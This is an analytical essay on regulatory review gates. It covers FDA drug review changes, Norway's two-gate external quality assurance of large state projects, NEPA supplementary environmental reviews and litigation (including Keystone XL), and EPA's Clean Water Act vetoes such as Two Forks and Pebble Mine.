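The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions* describes the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a programme the FDA announced in July 2025 to cut reviews of selected drugs from six to eight months to one or two. Companies could submit most of an application before a trial had finished, and a council of senior officials would then discuss each drug. Aaron Kesselheim, a physician at Harvard Medical School, doubted that FDA reviewers, who normally analyse a company's data from scratch, had the resources to do so in one or two months. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the agency's reviews of cancer drugs, said that the firewall between political appointees and review decisions no longer held (Sutter, 2026, *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur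 Says*).

The commissioner, Marty Makary, also announced that the FDA would require one pivotal trial, the kind on which an approval rests, instead of the traditional two. Steinbrook (2026), in *Outrage of the Month*, traces the two-trial standard to the FDA's reading of a 1962 law, and notes that in 1997 Congress allowed approval based on one trial with confirmatory evidence. By the usual statistical test, a useless drug has about a one in 40 chance of appearing to work in a single trial, and a one in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent trials. Requiring a second trial also causes more effective drugs to be rejected. If each trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a real benefit, an effective drug passes both only 81 percent of the time. If both trials use the same misleading endpoint, the second adds much less protection than these figures suggest.

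Makary left in May 2026. *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, describes a slower and more deliberate approach under the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas. Diamantas also retreated from policies that Makary had issued in journal articles, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals (*Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*). Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the FDA quietly shelved the voucher programme in November. The agency also appeared to stop publishing its refusal letters. Those letters can show other companies what evidence the agency considers inadequate, so withholding them may lead to avoidable refusals. Barrie (2026) notes in *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* that experts had consistently questioned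 how the agency awarded the vouchers.

The FDA's output held mostly steady despite changes in its leadership. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) counted 79 decisions in the first half of 2026, compared with 85 a year earlier, while approvals of novel drugs rose from 19 to 26. These counts partly reflect earlier work, and in November the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). The counts also don't show that the agency became less predictable. In February, a senior official refused to accept Moderna's application for a flu vaccine, and the agency soon reversed the decision. It is too early to judge whether the voucher programme made any drug less safe. The Scientist's count, made while the programme was running, included only three approvals and one rejection.

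### Norway's two gates

Norway introduced its gates to control public spending after several large state projects went badly over budget in the 1980s and 1990s. A government working group found overruns in 8 of the 11 projects it examined. *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) describes the system that followed. From 2000, every state project with an estimated cost above 500 million kroner, then about 60 million euros, needed an outside review before parliament funded it. The government raised the threshold to 750 million kroner in 2011. Oil investments and state-owned limited companies are exempt.

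In 2005 the government added an earlier gate, at the choice of concept. Before the cabinet allows detailed planning, reviewers examine the costs and benefits of the alternatives, which might include a bridge, a tunnel or a better ferry. At the funding gate, when the concept is already settled, reviewers examine the management plan, a complete cost estimate and at least two ways of contracting the work, and produce their own cost estimate. The finance ministry selects the reviewers by competitive tender and excludes any firm that has already worked on the project.

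The reviewers express the cost as a range. The project has a 50 percent chance of staying within the lower figure, P50, and an 85 percent chance of staying within the higher one, P85. Parliament normally sets the budget slightly below P85, but the agency building the road must manage the project to roughly P50 and needs its ministry's consent to spend more. This provides a reserve for bad luck without giving the agency control of it, since the agency would then have little reason to save it. Parliament may ignore the reviewers' advice.

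Odeck and colleagues compared 18 large road projects from before the funding gate was introduced with 22 from after it. In the earlier group, final costs exceeded the estimate by 13 percent on average, and 72 percent of projects ran over. In the later group, final costs averaged 10.8 percent below the estimate, and 27 percent of projects ran over. Odeck and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Samset and Volden, which found that 32 of 40 reviewed projects, including railways, defence and computer systems, stayed within the budget set by parliament.

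The estimates did not become more accurate, however. They went from about 13 percent too low on average to about 11 percent too high. Odeck and colleagues conclude that the road authorities inflated their figures to avoid overruns. Across the 22 projects, the estimates exceeded the final costs by about 3.4 billion kroner, money that the government could have committed to other projects sooner. The outside reviewers' estimates were only about 3 percent too high.

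### What a before-and-after comparison can prove

The comparison shows that large Norwegian road projects became much less likely to exceed their approved budgets. It is weaker evidence that the gate made them cheaper, because a government can also reduce overruns by approving larger budgets. Suppose a road usually costs 100 million kroner and parliament begins to budget 112 million to allow for unexpected costs. The average road then costs almost 11 percent less than its budget, even though construction is no more efficient.

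Part of that margin is deliberate, since a budget near P85 should usually exceed the final cost. A fairer test is how often costs exceed P85, which should happen in about 15 percent of projects. It happened in 6 of the 22 projects, or 27 percent, but if the true rate were 15 percent, a sample this small would still include at least 6 such overruns about one time in ten. A presentation on Norwegian road projects from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) puts the share at 35 percent and attributes overruns partly to underestimated risks and difficult soil. Even with a formal method for estimating uncertainty, planners appear to underestimate how badly a project can go.

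Something else may also have changed around 2000, so Odeck and colleagues looked at smaller projects. On roads costing less than 50 million kroner, the average overrun was about 11 percent in both periods, so a general improvement in Norwegian road building cannot explain the results. But projects above 100 million kroner that were too small for outside review also improved. Odeck and colleagues suggest that better habits spread from the reviewed projects to others that used the same estimating procedures. A reorganisation of the roads administration may instead have improved all of its larger projects, as Odeck suggested in an earlier paper.

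The comparison is also difficult because Norway created the gate after a run of scandals, and a better period tends to follow an unusually bad one whatever the government does. The study also includes only completed projects, so the later group may be missing the slowest and most troubled ones. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) supports the Norwegian approach, but it credits better estimating methods combined with outside review. A country that copied only one of the two might get a smaller benefit.

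The largest gap in the studies is that their overrun figures leave out cost increases during planning, how long the reviews took, and whether the roads were worth building. Welde, Odeck and Saxebol (2015) found that the estimated cost of Norwegian road projects rises by 30 to 50 percent during planning, before parliament votes on the money, while the average overrun after that vote is negligible. A project can therefore look cheap when officials choose it, become much more expensive during planning, and still finish within budget. The concept gate comes early enough to deal with this problem, but the overrun figures cannot show whether it does. Without data on review times and the value of the roads, they also cannot show whether the gates justified their delay.

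### What makes a gate informative

A gate is informative if good projects are more likely to pass it than bad ones. Suppose one in five drug candidates works, and a gate passes 80 percent of those that work and 20 percent of those that do not. Of every 100 candidates, 32 pass, and half of these work. If the gate passes everything, the share that works remains one in five, however much documentation applicants submit. A gate that passes everything can still encourage applicants to prepare better, but only while they believe they might be rejected.

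The FDA turned down half of the drugs in Sacks and colleagues' sample at the first attempt, and more than half of those had not won approval by the end of the study. This record makes the threat of refusal credible and gives companies good reason to abandon a weak drug before spending money on phase 3. In Norway, by contrast, reviewers at the funding gate can only advise, and by then years of planning have created expectations in the towns along a proposed road. The reviewers' influence on the budget is easier to see than any influence on whether the road goes ahead.

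A gate is also more informative when the applicant and the reviewer agree beforehand on what will count as success. If a company measures ten unrelated outcomes for a useless drug and reports the best one, the chance that the drug appears to work rises from one in 40 to more than one in five. Sacks and colleagues found 17 drugs the FDA had refused that had worked only in some trials, at some sites or in groups of patients outside the original plan. The FDA could discount those results because the companies had written down beforehand what they would test. Similarly, once a Norwegian agency has committed to P50 and P85 cost estimates, anyone can later check whether they were too optimistic.

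Finally, the gate should come while little is at stake but after the project has produced useful evidence. Phase 1 limits the harm from a dangerous drug to a few dozen people, but it can reveal only common and fairly quick effects. No affordable trial removes this trade-off. A side effect that affects one user in 10,000 has about a 26 percent chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 patients, so some harmful drugs will pass every gate. The FDA therefore has to keep monitoring drugs after approval, and to reopen its decision when doctors report harms that the trials were too small to find.

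## Supplementary reviews in US environmental law

American environmental law can also require agencies to review a project more than once. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970, a federal agency must study the environmental effects of a dam, road, pipeline or other project before deciding whether to fund or permit it. The agency may have to repeat part of that study if the project or the evidence changes.

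### From notice to lawsuit

Most federal decisions need little study. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) cites an official estimate that about 95 percent fall into categories that agencies have already found to do no significant harm, and nearly 5 percent need a short environmental assessment. An agency must write a full environmental impact statement only when it expects significant effects.

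The agency begins with a notice of intent, which describes the project and asks the public what the study should cover. Next it publishes a draft statement comparing the project with alternatives, including doing nothing. The public and other agencies comment on the draft, and the agency responds in a final statement. It then issues a record of decision, which announces its choice. Opponents can now sue, which they could not do earlier because the draft was not a final decision. A judge asks whether the agency followed the required steps and took a "hard look" at the likely effects. If it did not, the judge can send the study back and stop work on the project until the agency fixes the study.

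NEPA requires agencies to study environmental damage but not to avoid it. An agency could find that a dam would destroy a salmon run, explain this clearly and then approve the dam, unless another law protects the salmon.

Judges tend to defer to an agency's conclusions but are much stricter about anything it left out. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) describes how opponents therefore look for an effect or alternative that the agency missed, while the agency tries to study everything in advance, a practice known as litigation-proofing. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements, most of them shorter than 15 pages. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, plus another 1,042 pages of appendices.

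### When an agency must look again

An agency must supplement its statement if it makes a substantial change to the project that matters for the environment, or if significant new information appears. The supplement normally goes through a draft, public comment and a final version, but it covers only the questions that have changed.

The leading case on new information is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), which concerned a dam that the Army Corps of Engineers planned on Elk Creek in Oregon. The Corps completed its first impact statement in 1971. According to a case summary from AASHTO, an association of state transportation officials, the Corps acknowledged in that statement that it needed to study how muddy the dam would make the water. It did the studies and issued a supplement in 1980, which predicted no major effect on fish. Construction then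 began.

Opponents argued that two newer documents required a second supplement. In one, state biologists suggested the dam would harm fishing downstream. The other, a federal soil survey, could be read as predicting muddier water than the Corps expected. The Corps reviewed both in a short report and decided that neither changed its conclusions enough to matter. The court unanimously upheld that decision. Justice Stevens wrote that the Corps' in-depth studies of muddiness in 1974 and 1979 gave it a legitimate reason not to write another supplement on the subject.

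Under *Marsh*, an agency must do a supplementary review if part of the federal action remains and new information shows significant effects that the agency has not considered. This test resembles the reasoning in the dam model, but it does not weigh the cost of delay in each case.

The agency first decides whether new information matters, even when it is also the builder. A court can overturn that decision only if it is "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means it lacks a reasonable basis. In a later case about changes to another Corps project, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that judges are not free to substitute their "own judgment for that of the agency".

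The Corps won in the Supreme Court but never finished the Elk Creek dam. An earlier court order had stopped construction at about a third of the planned height. In 2008 the Corps cut a notch through the dam to let fish pass.

### Three more rounds for Keystone XL

In 2008, the Canadian company TransCanada applied to build Keystone XL, a pipeline to carry crude oil from Alberta to the United States. Because the pipeline would cross the border, it needed a presidential permit, and the State Department had to judge whether the project served the national interest. The department published a notice of intent to prepare an environmental impact statement in January 2009 and a draft of the statement in April 2010.

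The Environmental Protection Agency called the draft inadequate. The agency can block some sites outright under a different law, but here it only commented. In April 2011 the State Department issued a supplemental draft with more analysis of oil spills, greenhouse gas emissions and alternative routes. The route did not change and still crossed the Nebraska Sand Hills, a region of grass-covered dunes above shallow groundwater, but TransCanada agreed to 57 special safety conditions that the federal pipeline regulator had drawn up. The final statement, in August 2011, predicted no significant effects on most resources along the route.

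Nebraskans continued to object, and in November 2011 the department announced that it would study routes around the Sand Hills. Congress then gave President Obama 60 days to decide, a deadline that supporters of the pipeline hoped would speed up the project. In January 2012 he refused the permit, saying that the deadline left too little time for a proper review.

TransCanada applied again in May 2012, with a route that avoided the area Nebraska had mapped as the Sand Hills. It built the southern part of the pipeline separately, since that part crossed no border and needed no presidential permit. In January 2014, the State Department completed a second supplement, which covered the new northern route. The department found that approving or refusing the pipeline was unlikely to much affect how fast companies extracted oil from Alberta's oil sands, because trains could carry the oil instead.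 It added that low oil prices might change this conclusion, and prices fell sharply later that year.

Obama refused the permit again in November 2015. His secretary of state, John Kerry, argued that approval would undermine American leadership on climate change. In March 2017 the State Department under President Trump approved the pipeline, relying on the same 2014 study. Two administrations can draw opposite conclusions from one study because NEPA sets no rule for weighing climate policy against energy supply.

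The third supplement resulted from another change of route and a lawsuit. In November 2017 Nebraska's regulator approved a path through the state other than the one TransCanada preferred. In 2018 a federal judge in Montana ordered the State Department to study that path. He later blocked construction until the department had also updated its work on oil prices, combined emissions and spills. The department completed the supplement in December 2019. It covered the new path and updated the analysis but did not change the government's decision. By then Trump had replaced the disputed permit with one he issued himself, and an appeals court had dismissed the lawsuit as moot.

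President Biden revoked the Keystone XL pipeline's permit on his first day in office, in January 2021. The company abandoned the project that June, almost 13 years after it first applied. The extra rounds of review had helped to move the pipeline away from fragile land and had added safety conditions. Pressure from Nebraska may have done as much as federal review to change the route, and a first review that seriously considered other routes might have produced the same change years earlier. The project's fate finally depended on who won the presidential election, which was not something another supplementary review could have resolved.

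### What the official timelines leave out

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements. It found that the median time from notice of intent to final statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024. These figures exclude supplements, partly because some had no notice of intent from which to measure. Agencies issued final supplements for 106 actions between 2019 and 2024.

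By this measure, the review of Keystone XL took about two years and seven months, from January 2009 to August 2011. That is shorter than the median of 3.2 years for statements completed between 2010 and 2018. The measure leaves out the second and third supplements, the two refusals and the lawsuit.

Ruple and Race counted 329 supplements among 3,132 final statements from 2001 to 2013, or about one in ten. The official count also omits reviews that agencies withdrew or cancelled, and it assigns each statement to the year it was finished. A review that began in 2022 and was unfinished at the end of 2024 therefore does not affect the 2024 median. First statements completed in 2024 took less time than those completed in 2019, but we cannot tell from this whether difficult projects now get through the whole process sooner.

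### How often projects end up in court

Ruple and Race counted 1,499 lawsuits in official surveys covering 2001 to 2013, or about 115 a year, though their abstract describes these as court opinions. They estimated that agencies made about 51,000 decisions a year under NEPA, so opponents challenged roughly one in 450. Because nobody keeps a central record of the shorter reviews, the number of decisions is a rough estimate based on the number of full environmental impact statements.

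Bennon and Wilson instead started with 355 large energy and transport projects that had final statements published between 2010 and 2018, and searched legal databases for lawsuits against each one. They found lawsuits against 100 of them, or 28 percent, and 89 of the 100 involved a claim under NEPA.

| Group | Share challenged |
|---|---|
| All decisions under NEPA, 2001–2013 (Ruple and Race) | About 0.2% led to a lawsuit |
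| First full statements, 2001–2013 (Ruple and Race) | 16% led to a ruling on whether the statement was adequate |
| Large energy and transport projects, 2010–2018 (Bennon and Wilson) | 28% faced a lawsuit |
| Solar projects within that group (Bennon and Wilson) | 64% faced a lawsuit |

These figures can all be true because large projects are a tiny share of federal decisions. Bennon and Wilson's sample includes about 42 projects a year, of which about 12 faced a lawsuit. If agencies made 51,000 decisions a year and opponents challenged only those 12, fewer than one decision in 4,000 would end up in court, yet more than a quarter of the large projects would. The share of all decisions challenged is relevant to whether NEPA overwhelms the courts, but it is almost useless to a company planning a transmission line.

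The figure for solar power comes from only 22 projects, and it does not describe the whole industry because solar farms on private land often need no federal review. Reviews of these 22 projects took 2.4 years on average, compared with 9.6 years for new highways, 26 percent of which faced a lawsuit. Bennon and Wilson suggest that private investors accept a higher risk of a lawsuit in return for an earlier decision, while public road agencies keep revising their studies. Fear of a lawsuit may therefore delay a highway by years even if nobody sues.

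The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours permitting reform, examined 387 NEPA appeals from 2013 to 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* and found that agencies won about 80 percent. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of a review and the end of the appeal. That figure overstates the delay from a typical lawsuit, since it covers only disputes that reached an appeals court and includes the time before anyone sued. Work can also continue during a lawsuit unless a judge stops it. *The Procedural Hangover*, also from the institute, added lower-court cases, for a total of more than 1,400. The median project spent one year and seven months in legal proceedings, but 7 percent spent more than six years. In 26 percent of rulings, the judge found a legal flaw and required the agency to revise or redo its analysis.

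### Supplements and lawsuits

Projects with a supplement were more likely to face a lawsuit in Bennon and Wilson's data. Bennon and Wilson doubt that supplements cause lawsuits. An agency that expects to be sued has good reason to write another study, so the same controversy may lead to both the supplement and the lawsuit. Lawsuits were also associated with cancellation, but opponents may be more likely to sue over projects that were already in trouble.

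Ruple and Race report that from 2005 to 2013, judges found 15 percent of supplements inadequate, compared with 6.9 percent of first statements. Their breakdown of the outcomes suggests a different reading, because it lists the 32 defeats behind the 15 percent figure as cases in which the judge decided that a supplement was needed. That would normally mean the agency had not written one. In another 30 cases, the judge decided that no supplement was needed.

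If the breakdown is right, agencies that refused to do a supplementary review lost about half of the disputes that reached a ruling, despite the deference that *Marsh* gives them. The 15 percent figure would then be weak evidence about the quality of supplements. Opponents probably bring their stronger cases, so more than half of all refusals may be right. Of the 32 defeats, 23 came in 2006 and 2007.

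### Does another round improve the project?

Very few studies directly examine how supplementary reviews change projects. Bennon and Wilson recorded whether a project had a supplement, but not what it changed. The official timelines exclude supplements, and the litigation studies record who won, not how the project changed. Ruple and Race mention a handful of studies of how environmental review affected the outcomes of federal projects and plans, mainly for oil, gas and land management in the western United States, but describe them as covering a narrow range of projects in a limited area. A direct test would compare the route, design and predicted damage before and after each supplement across many projects, and none of these datasets allows that.

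Some indirect evidence suggests that public pressure changes designs. Bennon and Wilson cite research by Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow on American freeways, whose inflation-adjusted cost per mile more than tripled between 1956 and 1993. After 1970, new freeways followed more winding routes and included more structures, which suggests that local residents had gained influence over them. Brooks and Liscow measured cost but did not establish whether the more expensive roads did less environmental damage. Their work also concerns citizens' influence in general rather than supplements.

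Defenders of NEPA argue that its main benefit comes before anyone sues. An agency that must publish the damage a project would do, and compare the project with alternatives, has a reason to choose a less harmful design. If they are right, agencies may win so often in court partly because officials write better reviews when they know a judge might read them. Defenders can also point out that judges find real errors in about a quarter of rulings, and that environmental groups choose their cases with some care. According to figures that Ruple and Race cite, environmental groups won 35 percent of their lower-court cases, compared with 16 percent for other plaintiffs.

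Critics reply that even a failed lawsuit can do harm. Delay is so expensive that opponents can use the threat of it to obtain things unrelated to environmental damage. The planners of Boston's Big Dig, a huge road tunnel project, signed more than 1,500 agreements to offset its effects. These accounted for half the total cost, according to research that Bennon and Wilson cite. The process also favours people with local objections, because they are the ones who sue. A judge decides whether the agency has studied a solar farm's effect on a desert habitat, but does not weigh that effect against the pollution the solar farm would prevent.

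The Smokey Project in northern California is the Breakthrough Institute's leading example. In 2012 the US Forest Service approved a plan to thin trees and burn undergrowth on about 7,000 acres to reduce the risk of wildfire. An environmental group sued in 2013 to protect the northern spotted owl. In February 2017 a judge ruled that the agency had not adequately examined the owl's habitat and stopped the project until the agency supplied more information. The judge lifted the order in March 2018, after the agency had done so, and an appeals court ruled for the agency in 2019. In 2020, before substantial work had begun, the largest fire in California's history burned the entire site.

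The Breakthrough Institute accepts that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the fire. The judge's order lasted about 13 months and ended more than two years before the fire, so it cannot explain the whole delay. Still, the case illustrates a false assumption in many arguments about review, which is that the environment stays the same while officials study it. The dry forest became more dangerous in the meantime, and the owls lost habitat anyway.

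### Limits on time and pages

In 2023 Congress set a deadline of two years for an impact statement and one year for an environmental assessment. It also limited statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects. Government rules had recommended the same page limits since 1978, with little effect. Appendices do not count toward the limit, so an agency can move material into them. The deadlines and page limits shorten each round of review but do not restrict the number of rounds. Congress also barred courts from reviewing the environmental approvals for one project, the Mountain Valley Pipeline.

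The Council on Environmental Quality said in January 2025 that it was too early to measure the effect of the deadlines. Many of the statements that agencies finished in 2024 had begun before the law changed.

Ruple and Race warned that preparing statements quickly could be self-defeating, because faster agencies tended to face more lawsuits. Their comparison covers only eight agencies, and the pattern could easily be due to chance. A forest agency and a highway agency also differ in many ways besides speed. The warning is plausible, but the data provide little support for it.

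### The changes of 2025

The Supreme Court narrowed the scope for lawsuits in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote basin in Utah. The federal agency that approved the railway had written an environmental impact statement of about 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found that it should have looked more closely at the extra oil drilling and refining the railway might encourage.

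All eight justices who took part disagreed. The majority, in an opinion by Justice Kavanaugh, told judges to defer substantially to agencies about how much to study, and held that an agency need not examine the effects of separate projects such as future oil wells. A gap in a statement does not automatically invalidate the approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project had it filled the gap. Three justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds.

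The ruling weakens the incentive to search reviews for omissions, which had driven much of the litigation-proofing. It would also make it harder to win a case like the one against Keystone XL, where the judge faulted the State Department's analysis of oil markets and combined emissions. But some real omissions will go uncorrected, particularly where a project matters mainly because of what it encourages others to build.

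In February 2025, following an order from President Trump, the Council on Environmental Quality announced that it was withdrawing the central regulations that told agencies how to apply NEPA. The withdrawal took effect in April, and agencies now follow their own procedures. The change affects supplements because NEPA does not expressly mention them. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council*, the court based the duty to supplement partly on the purposes of the act and partly on regulations issued by the council and the Corps. The act's purposes still support that duty, but agencies have more freedom to decide what counts as a reason to supplement a review.

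### The permitting bills of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196. It would set deadlines, limit who may sue and restrict what courts can order. The Associated Press' *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025) quotes the bill's sponsor, Bruce Westerman, calling the existing process a "bureaucratic bottleneck". Jared Huffman, the leading Democrat on the committee responsible, replied that the bill treated reviews as a nuisance rather than a way to prevent costly mistakes. *House Committee Advances SPEED Act* (Morales, 2025) reports that the bill's sponsors wanted to write key parts of *Seven County* into law.

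The Senate passed a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026. The bill then went to the House, according to the Associated Press' *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews* (2026). Both clean energy and fossil fuel developers supported it, while many environmental groups opposed it.

Opponents of a project can currently wait up to six years before suing, although most sue within months. The Senate bill would give them 150 days, and would generally allow a lawsuit only from people who had raised the issue in detail during the comment period. According to Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026), a court that found a NEPA violation could generally no longer cancel the approval or stop work, and would instead send the matter back to the agency with a deadline.

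Letting construction continue during a supplementary review would avoid much of the delay, but it could also remove much of the review's benefit. If the review reveals a better route after a company has laid half of a pipeline, the agency can do little with the information.

The bill would restrict agencies as well as opponents. National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026) describes limits on when an agency may revisit an approval it has issued. As introduced, the bill would let an agency revoke a valid permit only in specific circumstances, such as fraud. According to Contractor's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 Hopes to Modernize Federal* (2026), it would also put the burden of proof on the agency and let courts award damages. Approvals for ordinary projects would thus be harder to reopen, as some reactor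 licences already are on settled questions.

After Keystone XL and the Trump administration's moves against wind and solar projects, developers have good reason to want a rule that stops a new president from reversing an approval for political reasons. A permit that lasts only until the next election is a poor basis for a project that takes ten years to build. But the same rule may also stop an agency from responding to a flood, a new study or a discovery during construction. How well the bill separates these cases depends on its exceptions and, if the House agrees to it, on how courts interpret them.

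## Vetoes by agencies and local communities

When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) criticised the first Keystone XL study, the State Department could still proceed. But EPA can block a mine that would bury salmon streams, even when the Army Corps of Engineers is ready to grant a permit. Some communities have a similar power over facilities that nobody else wants. A project can also end without a formal refusal if a legislature withholds the money or an office never answers the application.

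| Who can stop the project | When | Must it give reasons? | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, under the Clean Water Act | Before, during or after a permit application | Yes | A court, Congress or a later head of EPA |
| A Finnish municipality chosen for a nuclear waste repository | Before the government's decision in principle | No | Nobody, unless parliament changes the law |
| A Swedish municipality in the same position | Before the government approves the repository | No | The government, in exceptional cases |
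| Nevada, under a 1982 law on nuclear waste | Within 60 days of the president's choice of site | Yes | A majority in both houses of Congress |
| Congress, by not funding a project | In each year's budget | No | A later Congress |

### EPA's power over the Corps

Putting soil, rock or other fill into American rivers or wetlands generally requires a permit under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, usually from the Army Corps of Engineers. Section 404(c) lets the EPA rule out a site if the fill would unacceptably harm municipal water supplies, fisheries, wildlife or recreation.

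EPA's regional office first warns the Corps and the applicant, who have 15 days to show that the harm will not occur or that they will correct it. If they fail, the office publishes a proposal, takes public comments and sends a recommendation to headquarters, which decides. By the dates in EPA's chronology, the process took just over five months for the Yazoo Pumps, a Mississippi flood-control project vetoed in 2008, and just over nine months for the Spruce No. 1 coal mine in West Virginia, vetoed in 2011.

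EPA can veto a project before anyone has applied for a permit, while an application is pending, or after the Corps has granted the permit, according to the agency's *Veto Authority*. Spruce had held its permit for four years when EPA vetoed it. In an early case, North Miami applied to build golf courses and tennis courts beside Biscayne Bay, then decided to use garbage as fill. EPA blocked the project in January 1981, according to Roll Call's *EPA's Rare 'Veto' Power Used Most Under Reagan* (2013).

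EPA counts only 14 completed vetoes in more than 50 years, while the Corps authorises about 74,000 activities a year. If the Corps had always authorised that many, EPA would have vetoed about one for every 250,000 permitted. Most of those activities are small, however, so a large dam or mine faces a much higher risk of veto. The legal scholars Blumm and Mering describe one federal agency's power to veto another's decisions as perhaps unprecedented in environmental law, and suggest this may be why EPA has used it so rarely.

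The Corps cannot override a veto, but a court can strike it down and Congress can exempt a project. The Clean Water Act exempts some projects that Congress authorised or funded after receiving an environmental impact statement. Supporters of the Yazoo Pumps argued in court that this exemption covered their project, but lost. In its ruling, published by Justia, the court called the exemption narrow.

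### Two Forks and Denver's water

In the 1980s, Denver's water utility and dozens of suburbs planned the Two Forks dam, about 600 feet high, on the South Platte River. It would have cost around a billion dollars and flooded a canyon known for its trout. The applicants spent roughly 40 million dollars on environmental studies, and by early 1989 the Corps was preparing to grant the permit. That March, William Reilly, the new head of EPA, began the veto process against the advice of his own regional office. EPA issued the final veto in November 1990, finding that the dam would do unacceptable damage to fishing and recreation and that the region had less harmful ways to obtain water.

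Denver finished installing meters in homes that had paid a flat rate for water, promoted conservation and opened a plant in 2004 to recycle wastewater for parks and industry. Its total water use fell after a severe drought in 2002, even though the population kept growing. At least part of the predicted need for Two Forks was therefore avoidable. Suburbs without Denver's old water rights had a harder time, and some relied more heavily on deep aquifers that refill very slowly. Several suburban water districts sued over the veto and lost in 1996.

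Denver also decided to raise an existing dam at Gross Reservoir, which would add far less storage than Two Forks would have. It began seeking permits in 2003 and started construction in 2022. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that the Corps had broken environmental law in approving the work. The veto probably saved the canyon and a good deal of money, but it came only after years of expensive study, and the alternatives also went through long reviews.

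### Pebble Mine, from 2014 to 2026

The Pebble deposit in south-western Alaska contains copper and gold, and lies upstream of Bristol Bay, which has one of the world's largest wild salmon fisheries. EPA first moved to restrict mining there on 21 July 2014 (Leske 2019, *Veto-ing the Veto?*), before the developer, Northern Dynasty Minerals, had applied for a permit. The company objected that EPA was judging a hypothetical mine, and sued.

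The company applied in 2017, after settling with EPA. EPA withdrew its proposed restrictions in 2019, but the Corps refused the permit in 2020 because of the mine's environmental effects. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* records that both decisions came during President Trump's first term. EPA vetoed the mine in January 2023, more than eight years after first proposing restrictions. According to *Pebble Mine*, by NRDC, an environmental group that opposes the project, the Corps reconsidered its refusal in 2024 and called the veto a "controlling factor" that Corps officials could not change.

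NRDC's *Suits Target Veto, but Pebble Mine Opposition Will Never End* describes how Alaska tried to take the dispute straight to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear it in January 2024. The lower court then heard objections from the state and the company. In June 2026 the second Trump administration defended the veto, according to *Trump defends Biden's Alaska mine veto in court* (Willson, 2026).

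Judge Sharon Gleason upheld EPA's veto of the Pebble Mine in Alaska, in a decision that Northern Dynasty Minerals announced on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Alaska Court Decides Pebble Veto Case* (2026), she accepted EPA's findings about salmon streams, other streams and water flow, but rejected its reliance on lost wetlands because the Supreme Court had since narrowed the range of wetlands that the Clean Water Act protects. *Alaska Judge Upholds EPA's Pebble Mine Discharge Ban* (Lotshaw, 2026) and *Federal judge upholds EPA's extraordinary ban of Pebble Mine in Alaska* (Brooks, 2026) also report that the ban stands. The company may appeal or submit a modified plan.

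The company also argued that a likely effect was not enough for a veto, because the Clean Water Act allows one when the fill "will" have an unacceptable effect. Gleason accepted EPA's reading, which requires only that the harm be reasonably likely. Under the company's reading, EPA could rarely block a mine before it was built, because forecasts of damage to a fishery are almost never certain. The lower standard stops more harmful projects but will sometimes block acceptable ones.

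There is also disagreement about whether EPA should consider economic costs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Northern Dynasty Minerals Ltd. v. EPA* (2025) summarises a brief arguing that EPA wrongly read the law as barring it from doing so. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, made a similar argument in his 2016 dissent in the Spruce case. In the earlier dam model, an agency that ignores these costs counts the loss from a flawed project but not the value of a sound one. The opposing view is that the Corps already weighs economic benefits when it considers a permit, and that EPA's job is to set a limit on the damage.

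### Does the threat of a veto change projects?

Fourteen vetoes in half a century could mean that developers fear EPA and redesign their projects before it acts, or that EPA is so reluctant to use the power that developers ignore it. The count alone doesn't show which is true. A better test would compare designs before and after EPA's warnings, including the warnings that never led to a veto.

Pebble provides a partial test because EPA published proposed numerical limits in 2014, which would have prohibited a mine that destroyed at least five miles of salmon streams or at least 1,100 acres of wetlands. Three years later, the company submitted a plan for a much smaller mine than those it had discussed before, so EPA's threat may have had some effect. But investors and the Alaskan public had also objected to the larger mine, and the smaller one would still have destroyed about 8.5 miles of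 salmon streams and 2,100 acres of wetlands.

After the veto, the company went to court instead of redesigning the mine again. *Alaskan Mine Project Sticks to Plan in Battle to Lift Veto* (Attwood and Dlouhy, 2025) reported that the company had submitted no revised proposal, even though Trump administration officials had encouraged one. A developer has little reason to pay for a smaller mine while it still hopes that a judge or a new administration will allow the larger one. After it lost in court, the company said for the first time that it might change the plan.

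Agencies can also change their minds about what a veto covers. After the Corps proposed a modified version of the Yazoo Pumps, EPA decided in 2020 that its 2008 veto did not apply to the new design, then reversed that decision in 2021. The threat of a veto works best when applicants know what would satisfy the agency and expect its answer to last.

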